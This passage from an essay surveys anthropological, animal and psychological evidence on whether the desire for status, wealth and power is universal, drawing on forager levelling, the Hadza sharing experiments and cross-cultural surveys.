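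Anderson and Hildreth also surveyed 715 Americans online. Respondents tended to prefer having more status than others, even when this meant that everyone, including themselves, had less. One choice was between a status of 5 among people who averaged 6 and a status of 4.5 among people who averaged 4. But respondents had read in the survey that groups tend to follow the wishes of high-status people. If members of a group disagree, someone who wants to get his way needs more influence than the others, so he could choose the second option without caring about superiority as such. The two studies make it likely that people care how their status compares with others', at least in groups like these, but they don't show that equal respect would leave people dissatisfied in a group they had lived in for years.

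### Other species

Comparing other animals is one way to test whether the desire for rank is contingent on evolution. If the desire depends on a certain way of life, species that live differently should lack it.

Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2021), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, combined 444 results on 86 species. Higher-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully, and their advantage was about as large when food was scarce as when it was plentiful. The advantage was largest in species such as meerkats, where one dominant female breeds and the others help raise her young. It was also larger than usual where the females in a group were unrelated. Shivani and colleagues warn that the true effects may be smaller, partly because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

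High rank can be valuable without every animal striving for it. In spotted hyenas, mothers help their daughters inherit the rank just below their own, so a female's rank depends more on her birth than on her ambition. Shivani and colleagues raise the possibility that selection favours females who find the best place open to them, which may be well below the top for an animal that is small or without allies. Such a desire would depend on a person's prospects, and many people would reasonably feel little of it.

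Orangutans show that an intelligent ape can live without a place in a group hierarchy, although the males still compete with one another. People who doubt that intelligence brings a desire for rank, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, often cite them. Orangutans make tools, and the adults spend most of their time alone, so a female has no troop in which to gain rank. A fully grown male, however, develops large cheek pads, announces himself with calls that carry through the forest, and may fight other fully grown males.

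Rank matters even among bonobos, which have a reputation for being peaceful. Their gentler social life has changed how they get ahead. Females support one another and often outrank males, and a male's prospects depend partly on his mother. Martin Surbeck and colleagues reported in 2019 that males whose mothers lived in the group were about three times as likely to father offspring.

The octopus is a better example of intelligence without rank. Octopuses can open jars, and some carry coconut shells to use as shelters. Most species live alone and meet mainly to mate, fight or eat one another. At a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia, researchers have seen octopuses darken and stand tall before advancing on a rival, which often retreats. They seem to be competing for space or a mate, and there is little reason to think an octopus cares afterwards what its neighbours think of it.

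Rank also appears in animals with very little intelligence. Hens have a pecking order, and so do some paper wasps, whose brains are smaller than a grain of rice. So rank seems to be tied much more closely to group living than to intelligence. But group living alone doesn't produce rank, since herring in a shoal of thousands have none. Hierarchies tend to form where the same individuals keep meeting and one can keep another from something it wants.

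Wasps, hens and hyenas evolved hierarchies independently, so human concern with rank is unlikely to be an accident of our ancestry. Another social species that competed as we do might well develop a similar concern. But that concern would come from its way of life, so an equally intelligent species that lived mostly alone, as octopuses do, might not develop it.

### What selection could have built in

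The comparison with animals mainly concerns dominance. Prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense requires individuals who have a lot to learn from each other, so a desire for admiration probably depends on a more unusual evolutionary history than a readiness to fight for rank does.

Selection could make something rewarding only if our ancestors met it often enough for it to affect how many children they had. They were regularly listened to or ignored, and admired or laughed at. But for nearly all of our evolutionary history they had no money, and people who move camp every few weeks can't keep much property. *Polygyny without wealth* describes the BaYaka, African foragers among whom some men have two wives although nobody accumulates wealth. Popularity, measured by whom people chose to give gifts to, predicted which men had two wives.

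Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that wealth, hunting skill, strength and influence had about equally strong links with reproductive success. They suggest that whatever earns status in a society can improve a man's reproductive success equally well there. If so, it would have been more useful to inherit a desire for status, and learn locally what earns it, than to inherit a desire for cattle or land. Someone with that desire would come to want money in a society that admires the rich. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* offers some support for this, finding that the respect people receive predicts their self-esteem better than their socioeconomic position does.

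A desire for fame could arise in much the same way, if people respond to admiring strangers as their ancestors responded to admiring neighbours. Selection may also have left some people with a desire to command others, since our ancestors presumably had dominance hierarchies long before they had prestige. But that is harder to reconcile with the fact that many people turn down power.

Another possibility is that people inherit much less than a desire for high rank. An infant who enjoys being smiled at and hates being ignored can already start learning what impresses the people around him. The existing evidence supports an inborn concern with how others regard us, but it doesn't yet show how much of the desire to rank above them is also inborn.

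## What changes from one society to another

Even if all humans are born caring how others regard them, a culture could make a large difference. It could weaken the desire itself, so that people who grow up in it care less about rank. It could change what satisfies the desire, as when one village admires good singers and the next admires owners of cattle. Or people could have the same desire but punish anyone who acts on it. A visitor may be unable to tell these apart. In a village where nobody boasts, people may have no wish to stand out, they may earn respect by being modest, or they may fear what the neighbours would do.

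The desire for wealth, status and power is contingent on culture only if the desire itself varies between societies. Societies might instead differ in what earns respect or in what people can get away with, and those differences would still greatly affect how people live.

### Levelling among foragers

Levelling is the practice of stopping any member of a group from gaining rank or hoarding goods. The anthropologist Richard Lee gave the best-known description of it in a 1969 article about Christmas among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari desert whom he called the !Kung. To thank his hosts, he bought the largest ox he could find for the feast. For days people told him that it was a bag of bones and that everyone would go home hungry, though they knew this was false and thought it very funny. When they slaughtered the ox, it was thick with fat and fed the whole gathering for two days.

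The anthropologist Richard Lee learned that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittle their own successful hunters. A man who has killed a large animal should sit down quietly and, if someone asks, say that he saw nothing much. The people who help him carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. A man named Tomazho told Lee that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, so they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

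Everyone still knows who the good hunters are, so the insults don't prevent respect. Tomazho was worried that a hunter might use that respect to give orders. In this case levelling seems to target power over others more than status.

Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, argued in the 1990s that such groups do have a hierarchy, but one in which the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. On his account, humans inherited from their ape ancestors both a tendency to dominate and a strong dislike of submitting. One man can't overpower everyone else if they combine, especially when all the men have weapons. The others begin with criticism and ridicule, and if these fail they may ignore him, move away, expel him or kill him. Lee recorded a case in which a Ju/'hoansi community jointly killed a man who had killed several people.

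A small calculation shows why ambitious people might support such a system. Suppose that a camp has 30 adults and that life among equals is worth 1 to each of them. Ruling the camp would be worth 10, and living under a ruler would be worth 0.5. Someone with the same chance as everyone else of becoming the ruler can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{30}\times 10 + \tfrac{29}{30}\times 0.5 \approx 0.82$$

from a hierarchy, which is less than 1. He would love to rule, but he should still help to stop anyone from ruling. A strong man who gives himself a 1 in 3 chance can expect about 3.7, so he would prefer a hierarchy, and the others have to restrain him.

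Equality is therefore compatible with a universal desire for power, but it doesn't prove that the desire is universal, because a group needs to defend itself even if only one member in fifty wants to rule. Levelling shows that some people in these societies have wanted power, or at least that their neighbours expect them to.

Groups other than the Ju/'hoansi also practise levelling. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compared four independent African hunter-gatherer groups and found common patterns in how they maintain equality.

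### Equality from self-interest

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find in *Egalitarianism is not Equality* that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in physical abilities, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property or land, and number of children. They reject the view, common among writers outside anthropology, that foragers prefer equality for its own sake. If that view were right, foragers would be good evidence that a culture can replace the desire for wealth and rank with something else. They propose to call a society egalitarian if circumstances allow most people to secure their own food, status and autonomy, whether or not the results are equal.

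They explain the relative equality of these societies by six processes, all of which a self-interested person could take part in:

- In demand sharing, people ask for a share of what someone else has, and the owner finds it hard to refuse.
- By pooling risk, a hunter who shares today can expect meat when he comes home with nothing.
- Levelling protects each person from someone who might otherwise give him orders.
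- People build reputations by being generous, which wins them friends and allies.
- Groups decide by consensus, so a would-be leader has to persuade people.
- Anyone who dislikes how others treat him can move to another camp.

On this account, the desire for status helps to keep people equal, because each person resents being below someone else and can act on that resentment. However, several of the processes that keep people equal would work without any concern for status. Hunger is reason enough to demand meat, and wanting to be left alone is reason enough to walk away from a bully. So even if self-interest can explain equality, that is not independent evidence that everyone in these societies wants rank.

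*Are Humans Egalitarian?*, a critical post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that each process reduces only some kinds of inequality and that societies have varied greatly in which processes they used. For example, demand sharing spreads meat more evenly but doesn't affect who has the most influence in an argument.

In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's paper, Meliou and Ramoglou accept the explanation from self-interest but point out that people are not equally able to use these processes. A mother of small children with few relatives nearby may be unable to leave a camp, even if the rules allow it. In a discussion open to everyone, age, gender, family ties and a reputation for expertise affect whose opinion counts. These differences also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. If the mother never challenges the men who make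 the decisions, she may not want influence, or she may see no chance of getting it.

### The Hadza experiment

The Hadza of northern Tanzania number about 1,000, of whom roughly 250 still live mostly on wild foods. According to *Status does not predict stress*, their camps have an average of 30 adults and move about every six weeks. They share food widely. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 Hadza to divide food between themselves and another member of their camp, to find out whether they share because they like equality.

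*Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant sat with a researcher away from the camp and saw a photograph of themselves beside a face-down photograph of an anonymous campmate. Twelve tokens each stood for some dried banana chips. A coin toss decided whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. The participant could then give tokens, take tokens or leave them alone. Earlier experiments of this sort had usually let people give but not take, although much of the sharing in a real camp happens because someone asks.

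Of the people who started ahead, 40.9 per cent gave something away and 30 per cent took even more. Of those who started behind, nearly 59 per cent took tokens, and many took more than they needed to equalise the shares. Taking everything was the most common choice overall. Few participants were completely selfish, but most minded inequality mainly when they had the smaller share.

Both groups chose among the same divisions of 12 tokens, but those who started behind took tokens about twice as often as those who started ahead. This difference doesn't fit people who cared only about their own food, who would have taken everything from either starting point, or people who cared only about equality, who would always have ended with six each. Those who started behind may have disliked having less than someone else, or they may have thought that four tokens were too few. Comparing shares of 4 and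 8 with shares of 8 and 12 could help to separate these motives, since in the second case the person who is behind still has plenty.

The experiment is good evidence that unusual generosity alone doesn't explain why the Hadza share. It is weaker evidence about status, because the choice was private, so nobody could gain standing by taking a campmate's chips or earn thanks by giving chips away. In a camp, other people would have been watching, and an owner who refused to share would have had to live with them afterwards. Stibbard-Hawkes objects to headlines that call forager equality a myth. He thinks it is real, but that people have to keep pressing for it, with a lot of grumbling.

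Earlier experiments by the psychologist Coren Apicella, one of Smith's co-authors, suggest that how much people share depends more on local rules than on character. Hadza camps differed in how much their members contributed to a common pot. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that people who changed camps contributed about as much as their new neighbours did, which one would not expect if generosity or meanness were a fixed habit. People who adjust this quickly have probably learned what the new camp expects, and may still want much the same things as before.

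### What wealth requires

A forager who wanted to be rich would find it hard to accumulate wealth. The Hadza own knives, bows, arrows and skins, but little more than they can carry. Meat rots, and neighbours ask for it well before it does. The anthropologist James Woodburn noticed that Hadza men also gamble for arrows, knives and other goods. They evidently like winning these things, but because of the gambling, an object seldom stays with one owner for long.

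In 2009 Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues measured how far wealth passes from parents to children in 21 small-scale societies. They counted three kinds of wealth: material goods such as land and livestock, bodily assets such as strength and skill, and useful relationships such as exchange partners. For each kind they estimated a number $\beta$, which shows how strongly a child's wealth depends on the parents'. If $w$ is the logarithm of a family's wealth relative to the average, and $e$ is luck and everything else that parents don't pass on, the model is roughly

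$$w_{\text{child}} = \beta\, w_{\text{parent}} + e.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, children start out equal regardless of their parents' wealth, and if it is 1, they keep all of their parents' advantage on average.

| How people live | $\beta$ for all wealth | $\beta$ for material goods | Inequality (0 = none, 1 = one owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Gardening with simple tools | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
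| Herding | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Farming with ploughs or draught animals | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

If a herding family has twice the average herd, its children can expect about 1.6 times the average ($2^{0.67}$) and its grandchildren about 1.4 times. Among foragers, the children of a family with twice the average goods can expect only about 12 per cent more than the average, and its grandchildren 2 per cent more.

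Inheritance also turns ordinary luck into lasting inequality. If the spread of wealth stays the same from one generation to the next, the model implies that

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{1-\beta^2}.$$

With equal amounts of luck, inheritance at the foragers' rate for goods makes the variance in material wealth about 3 per cent larger than it would be with no inheritance, and inheritance at the herders' rate makes it 81 per cent larger. The anthropologists who knew each society also judged how much each kind of wealth mattered for a family's well-being. They gave material goods about 60 per cent of the weight among herders and plough farmers, and about 20 per cent among foragers and gardeners. The best tracker in a camp can leave his children advice, but someone who owns a hundred cattle can guard them, lend them and leave them to a son.

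Gardeners grow crops, but their wealth figures resemble those of foragers, so farming alone doesn't produce lasting wealth. Lasting wealth also requires goods that people can store, defend and hand on. Mobile camps have few such goods, so the absence of hoarding there is almost no evidence about whether their members could want wealth.

### Giving wealth away

Foragers with storable wealth can develop social ranks, as the peoples of the Pacific coast of Canada did. They dried huge quantities of salmon, and families owned the best fishing places. Although they did not farm, they had nobles, commoners and slaves.

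Among the Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older books call the Kwakiutl, a chief who wanted to claim a title held a feast called a potlatch. He invited other groups to witness his claim and gave them food, canoes and blankets, sometimes thousands of blankets. A guest of similar rank was expected to hold a potlatch of his own and give back more, or lose standing. In the fiercest contests, a chief might break or throw away a copper, a shield-shaped sheet of metal worth many blankets, to show he could afford the loss. Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951, partly because officials thought it kept people poor.

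A chief collected blankets in order to give them away at a potlatch, so for him wealth was a means to rank. This fits the pattern described in *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping*, where sharing may serve to gain and keep status in societies that can accumulate goods. But the host could expect to get much of the property back, with more added. Usually only someone with an inherited claim to a title could compete for it. Some anthropologists have also thought that the feasts moved food from villages with a good catch to villages with a bad one.

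A Ju/'hoansi hunter and a Kwakwaka'wakw chief both give away more than they keep. The hunter has to call his gift worthless, while the chief makes speeches about how splendid his is. The hunter's modesty is also a performance for an audience, and he would lose respect if he dropped it, so we can't infer from it that he doesn't care about his reputation. The two societies clearly differ in how a person may seek respect, but it is much less clear that they differ in whether he wants it.

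### What earns respect

*Human Status Criteria* (2020), by Buss, Durkee and colleagues, surveyed 2,751 people in 14 countries, including Brazil, China, Eritrea, Germany and Zimbabwe, to find out whether they agree about what earns respect. Participants rated up to 240 acts, traits and events from −4 to +4 by how much each would lower or raise someone's status and reputation among their peers. Being a trusted member of the group scored highest, with an average of 3.05. Intelligence scored 2.96, admission to a prestigious university 2.95, honesty 2.68, a well-paid job 2.64 and kindness 2.59. Being lazy, unreliable or nasty to others, or bringing shame on one's family, lowered status.

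When Buss and colleagues later asked new groups of Americans to rate the same list, their answers correlated highly with those from each country (0.73 to 0.95). The correlations are high partly because roughly half the items raise status and half lower it, and nearly everyone agrees that kindness is better than laziness. Suppose two countries agree only on which items are good and which are bad. If the good items average +2, the bad ones average −2, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 1, the countries' ratings would correlate at 0.8, even with no agreement about which good things matter most.

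The participants were also mostly young, averaging about 23, and many were probably students. American undergraduates had suggested most of the original items. People in Hadza camps would hardly have listed a prestigious university, but they might have listed finding honey, which the survey left out.

Still, people in such different places seem to respect one another for some of the same reasons. Trustworthiness, skill and generosity help others almost anywhere, while a university place or a well-paid job brings respect only where there are universities and wages.

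Whether the desire for respect leads people to seek power also depends on where they live. *Examining the connection between position-based power and social status across 70 cultures* (Wasiel, Górski and colleagues, 2025), the survey that Bettache and colleagues cite, asked 18,096 people about those "higher in the hierarchy" in their society, such as managers, judges, professors and police officers. Three questions measured how much control and influence these people have, and three measured their status by asking whether citizens admire them, whether they do their jobs well and whether everyone can rely on them. Answers were on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the rise in perceived status that went with a one-point rise in perceived power.

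| Region | Link from power to status |
|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 0.28 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.22 |
| Other Asian countries | 0.16 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.13 |
| Post-Soviet and Balkan countries outside the EU | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Western and EU countries | 0.03 (not significant) |

The link was stronger in cultures that value harmony over self-expression, and in cultures with strict norms. Wasiel and colleagues suggest that people in post-Soviet countries may distrust officials after decades of authoritarian rule, and that Westerners may be more willing to challenge authority.

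Perceived status was more strongly linked to how people thought the powerful used their position than to how much power they had. In an analysis that included both, a one-point rise in the belief that the powerful act for the benefit of others went with a rise of about 0.44 in perceived status, compared with about 0.20 for power itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statements that "each citizen can rely on" the powerful and that the powerful "take responsibility for" citizens' well-being mean nearly the same thing. Answers to the status questions were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many participants were students or easily reached volunteers, so the averages may not describe whole countries.

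None of the 18,096 people said whether they wanted power themselves, but the results suggest how the same desire could lead to different careers. A young woman who wants to be looked up to has a reason to join the civil service if her country respects officials, but she might do better as a surgeon if people there assume that officials are crooks. People in a country that distrusts officials may want respect just as much as people elsewhere, even if fewer of them seek office.

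### Whether a culture can remove the desire

The Zuni of New Mexico were once the standard example of a people without ambition. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934), the anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote that the ideal Zuni man never tries to lead and takes office only when others press him to, and that a man who wants power risks being accused of sorcery. She also reported that people who won too many footraces were barred from running. The Chinese anthropologist Li An-che, who later stayed with a Zuni family, wrote in 1937 that he saw plenty of competition for leadership, some of it violent. He thought Benedict had mistaken a polite manner for a lack of ambition. Her own evidence also suggests that the Zuni had ambitions, since they wouldn't have needed to bar habitual winners if nobody cared about winning.

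Living under levelling could still weaken a desire over time. If people learn to want whatever has brought them good things, someone whose boasts have brought only ridicule since childhood may stop wanting to boast. The desire should then stay weak for a while after the ridicule stops. If levelling instead only keeps people from acting on their desires, they should start to accumulate wealth as soon as they can.

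Something close to this test took place in the Kalahari. The archaeologist John Yellen described how Ju/'hoansi families settled down in the 1970s, started keeping goats and gained access to shop goods. Within a few years they built their huts further apart, with doors that no longer faced each other, and began to keep blankets, clothes and beads in locked trunks. These adults had grown up sharing, so that upbringing had not stopped them from wanting property. But they also lived near cattle owners and traders whose ways they could copy, and locking up a few blankets doesn't show that they wanted more than they could ever use.

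In the Hadza game, participants with more experience of schools, wage labour and the national Swahili culture were somewhat less likely to take from a campmate who had more. In an interview with Spokane Public Radio, *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Smith called it ironic that this leads to more inequality. If the pattern holds outside the game, some people in a market economy may become rich partly because others have learned to put up with having less, even if nobody has become greedier.

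One study hints that the desire for rank may itself be weaker in some places. *Status does not predict stress* found that Hadza women with lower status were not more stressed, although research in richer countries has often linked low standing to stress and poor health. Hadza women may care less about rank, or low rank may do them little harm because they can eat and be left in peace without high status. The population is so small that researchers could easily miss a modest effect.

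People in some societies have therefore had little chance to want wealth or high office, and a few years of new circumstances can make them want property. Societies whose members don't care about respect are much harder to find. Even the Ju/'hoansi, who have no chiefs and make fun of their best hunters, seem to care about it, because ridicule can restrain a hunter only if he minds being laughed at.

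## How much people differ in what they want

Every known society seems to have people who care about respect, but people within a society can differ greatly in how much they care. Two nurses on one ward may have the same training and salary, yet one applies for every promotion while the other would rather not be offered one. If the second nurse is healthy, has a real chance of promotion and still doesn't want it, the desire for rank is contingent on the individual. Most of the evidence about such differences comes from asking people what they want.

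### How much money would be enough

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this claim on 7,860 people. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that every lottery offered the same chance of winning. Participants therefore had no reason to avoid the larger prizes as less likely. Because the money came from a lottery, they also had no reason to think about the long hours or crimes that a fortune might require.

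Fewer than a quarter of people chose the $100 billion, Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, though everyone should have chosen it if everyone wanted as much money as possible. In 86 per cent of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth* that 39 per cent of people in Indonesia chose the $100 billion, compared with 32 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in Russia and 8 per cent in China.

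This is surprising, because they could have chosen more money without giving anything up. Anyone who thinks money is useful for almost any end has a reason to choose the largest prize, and could always give some of it away. Some participants may have thought that a huge fortune would spoil the life they had imagined, by attracting kidnappers or setting their relatives against one another. Others may have just worked out what their ideal life would cost, and would gladly have taken more. So the survey is better evidence of how much people think they need than of how much they would turn down. The sums they chose were also substantial, since $10 million brings in $400,000 a year at a return of 4 per cent.

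People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class and a country's level of economic development made little difference. The choice was more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept inequality, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception.

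According to Reynolds, those who chose $100 billion were also more likely to say they would use the money to address social problems, though most of them planned to use it for themselves. Someone who wants to end poverty in Indonesia would want $100 billion only as a means. But when participants ranked their values, those who chose $100 billion were no more concerned with helping others than the other participants were. They may have mentioned social problems because it is hard to think of another way to spend so much money.

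### Whether wants grow with income

A person who names a limited sum may still never be satisfied. A man who always wants twice what he has will want $2 million when he has $1 million, and $4 million once he has $2 million. The lottery question can't identify such a person, because he answers it only once.

Economists made a similar objection. They referred Bain and Bongiorno to the economist Richard Easterlin, who argues in *Income and Happiness* that people's material aspirations grow with their income over their lives. He used American surveys spanning 16 years, in which people said which of ten expensive goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, were part of the good life, and which they already had. On average they wanted about two more than they owned, and Easterlin concluded that this gap stayed the same as incomes rose.

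Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same data with all 11,865 respondents. Bain says Easterlin's studies used selected age groups and years, and that some used education as a substitute for income although the surveys recorded income. In the full data, about a third of respondents had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

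Reviewers replied that ten goods can't include everything a person might want. This is a serious problem for the new result. A woman who always wants two more goods than she has can report only one unfulfilled want when she owns nine of the ten, and none when she owns them all. The rich would then seem more satisfied simply because they had reached the end of the list. Bain answers that economists had not minded the short list when Easterlin used it, which is a fair complaint about the reviewers but doesn't answer their objection.

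Bain's better reply is that the surveys also asked about wealth in general, which can buy goods that are not on the list. Only about half the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. The proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. He connects the rise with cuts in public services, which left people to rely more on themselves, but many other things changed in America then.

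The two analyses also answer somewhat different questions. Easterlin followed people born in the same years from one survey to the next, to see how their wants changed as they grew richer. The finding that people with higher incomes have fewer unfulfilled wants comes from comparing different people, and someone who wanted little to begin with might feel satisfied on any good salary. *The Money Buffer Effect in China* cites research by the economist Alois Stutzer, who found that the income people aspire to rises with their own income and with the average income where they live. So the same person might want more money after moving to a richer town.

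Bain quotes a journal editor, also a professor of economics, who wrote that very few economists seriously believe in literal non-satiation, the assumption that people always want more. Bain takes this as a sign of dishonesty, since the textbooks say otherwise. The editor may only have meant that economists can use a weaker assumption, that most people would rather have somewhat more money than they have now. The lottery survey doesn't contradict this weaker assumption, because most participants presumably had much less than the sum they chose.

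### Status compared with other motives

Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison of the desire for status with other motives, in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. They surveyed 15,915 people, most of them young adults, in 42 countries. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The six statements about status included "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position" and "I do things to ensure that I don't lose the status I have." The table gives average scores for eight of the eleven scales.

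| Motive | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's partner | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for one's family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
| Caring for one's children | 5.37 | 5.76 |
| Getting along with a group | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Protecting oneself from dangerous people | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| Finding a new partner | 3.41 | 3.23 |

In every country and in both waves, people rated caring for their family higher, on average, than status. Only people with partners answered the questions about partners, and only people with children answered those about children. The second wave took place in the first year of the Covid pandemic, when concern about disease was much higher, but the average rating for status hardly changed.

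Some of the gap between family and status may come from the wording. Almost anyone can agree that caring for family is important, but agreeing that one acts to protect one's status sounds a little vain. The averages therefore don't prove that people would choose family over career if they had to.

In the first wave, average scores for status ran from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal. That is a wide range, but people within each country differed far more. If every country counts equally, the published figures imply a variance of about 1.08 within countries and 0.20 between their averages. The share that lies between countries is then

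$$\frac{0.20}{1.08+0.20} \approx 15\%.$$

The other 85 per cent comes from differences between people in the same country and any carelessness in their answers. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Spaniard would score higher than a randomly chosen Senegalese about one time in eleven, even though the two countries are at opposite ends of the range.

The country averages are also unstable. Between the two waves, the American average fell from 4.37 to 3.70, while the Spanish average rose from 3.76 to 4.26. Americans probably didn't become that much less ambitious in a few years. Pick and colleagues recruited whoever was easy to reach, including students and paid online workers, and the mix could have differed between waves. Senegalese participants also scored well above average on self-protection, avoiding disease and caring for family, so they may have been more inclined to agree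 with any statement.

With the same bell curve, about 30 per cent of all participants in the first wave would score below 4, the neutral midpoint, on status, but only about 1 per cent would score below 2. This means that many people say they care little about status, but very few say they don't care at all. That is compatible with the claim by Anderson and colleagues that the desire for status is universal, as long as "universal" doesn't mean "strong". *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2018) compares the desire with language, which is universal among humans although people differ in verbal ability.

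### How psychologists measure the desire for power

Psychologists usually define the desire for power broadly. *Navigating Motivation* (Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues, 2021) reviews definitions that include the desire to have an impact, to be strong and to influence others. A teacher who hopes to change her pupils' lives wants power in this sense, even if she would hate to run the school.

The American psychologist David McClelland preferred to measure the desire for power indirectly rather than ask people whether they like to be in charge. He showed people ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and asked them to write a story about each. Trained coders then counted the themes. A story scores for power if the captain threatens the man, tries to impress him or gives him advice he didn't ask for, and for affiliation if the two are old friends catching up.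 McClelland thought that the stories reveal motives people don't know they have, and that questionnaires measure what people believe about themselves.

Stories and questionnaires give almost unrelated measures of people's motives. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 167 correlations from 56 samples totalling 6,151 people. The correlation between the two methods was 0.13 across all motives. For power it was 0.04, with an interval that included zero.

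*Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* notes that unreliable measurement can make two measures look less related than they are. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose picture stories have a reliability of only 0.5 and questionnaires one of 0.8. If both measured the same desire, they should still correlate at about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$. Schultheiss (2021) argues in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives* that tests in which people look at pictures and judge ready-made statements about them seem to measure much the same thing as ordinary questionnaires.

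The two methods therefore give different estimates of how many people desire power, and often pick out different people. It isn't obvious which to trust. A police officer may write about threats and orders because she deals with them all day, whether or not she enjoys them. Someone who denies wanting power on a questionnaire may be hiding the desire or may not have noticed it.

### Power as freedom from other people

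People can also want power for different reasons. A head chef can tell the other cooks what to do, and she can cook what she likes without taking orders. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, call the first benefit influence and the second autonomy. In nine studies with participants from Europe, the United States and India, they tested which benefit makes people want power.

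The more people experienced power as autonomy, the more they wanted it, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict the desire. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied people's desire for power. This fits earlier research by M. Ena Inesi and colleagues. They found that people without power want more choice, while people with plenty of choice strive less for power, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It’s All About Control*.

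Autonomy is close to power in the decision-theoretic sense of having more options. If people who seek power mostly want autonomy, far fewer of them want to rule others than their ambitions suggest. This would also help explain why so many people turn down power. An accountant who already chooses her own hours and clients might gain no autonomy by becoming a manager, and she would have staff who need her attention.

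People might be reluctant to admit that they enjoy giving orders, so what they say about their reasons is weak evidence. The finding that gaining autonomy reduces the desire for power is stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on people explaining their motives. But the studies describe what usually matters to people, so a minority may still want to command others. As Hobbes thought, a few such people could have a large effect on everyone else.

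### Wanting money and fame, and being well

Psychologists who work on self-determination theory, an account of human needs and motivation, expect people who pursue wealth and fame not to thrive. One might expect these people to thrive if wealth and fame were basic human needs. The psychologists call wealth, fame and beauty extrinsic goals, and personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and health intrinsic ones.

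The latest large review of this research is *A meta-analysis of the dark side of the American dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022). It found that putting extrinsic goals ahead of intrinsic ones correlated at −0.22 with well-being (95 per cent interval −0.32 to −0.11) and at 0.23 with ill-being, such as anxiety or depression (0.17 to 0.30). An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (2014), combined 753 results from 259 samples and found a similar correlation of −0.19 between well-being and materialistic values and beliefs.

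These links are modest, and many people who put money first are doing perfectly well. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in well-being. If both measures follow bell curves, 57 per cent of people in the more extrinsic half would have below-average well-being, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

The figures from Bradshaw and colleagues also reflect the balance between two kinds of goal. Some people might score as extrinsic because they badly want to be rich, and others because they want money as much as most people do but care little about friends. If people in the second group are less happy, their indifference to friends may be the reason.

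We also can't learn from a correlation whether wanting money makes people unhappy. Someone who can't pay the rent is likely to be miserable and to think about money a lot. In a Croatian study, *Materialism, affective states, and life satisfaction*, demographic characteristics explained 10 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction, and materialism explained only 3 per cent. Of the three parts of materialism measured, only the belief that possessions bring happiness was associated with lower satisfaction. An unhappy person might easily come to believe this while looking for a way to feel better.

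Mahadevan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the desire for status. They asked 680 adults, mostly American, how much other people admired them and how much they wanted to be successful and admired. People who thought they had high status tended to have higher self-esteem and less anxiety, and the reverse was true of people who wanted it more. Those who thought they had more status also tended to want it slightly more, so a lack of status doesn't explain who wants it.

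Low standing was associated with poor psychological health about as strongly whether or not people said they wanted status. One explanation is that everybody wants respect, including those who say they don't. But the objections to the health studies in Anderson and colleagues' review also apply here. Low standing can harm people with no ambition, and unhappy people may underrate their own standing.

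### Reasons to hide the desire for status

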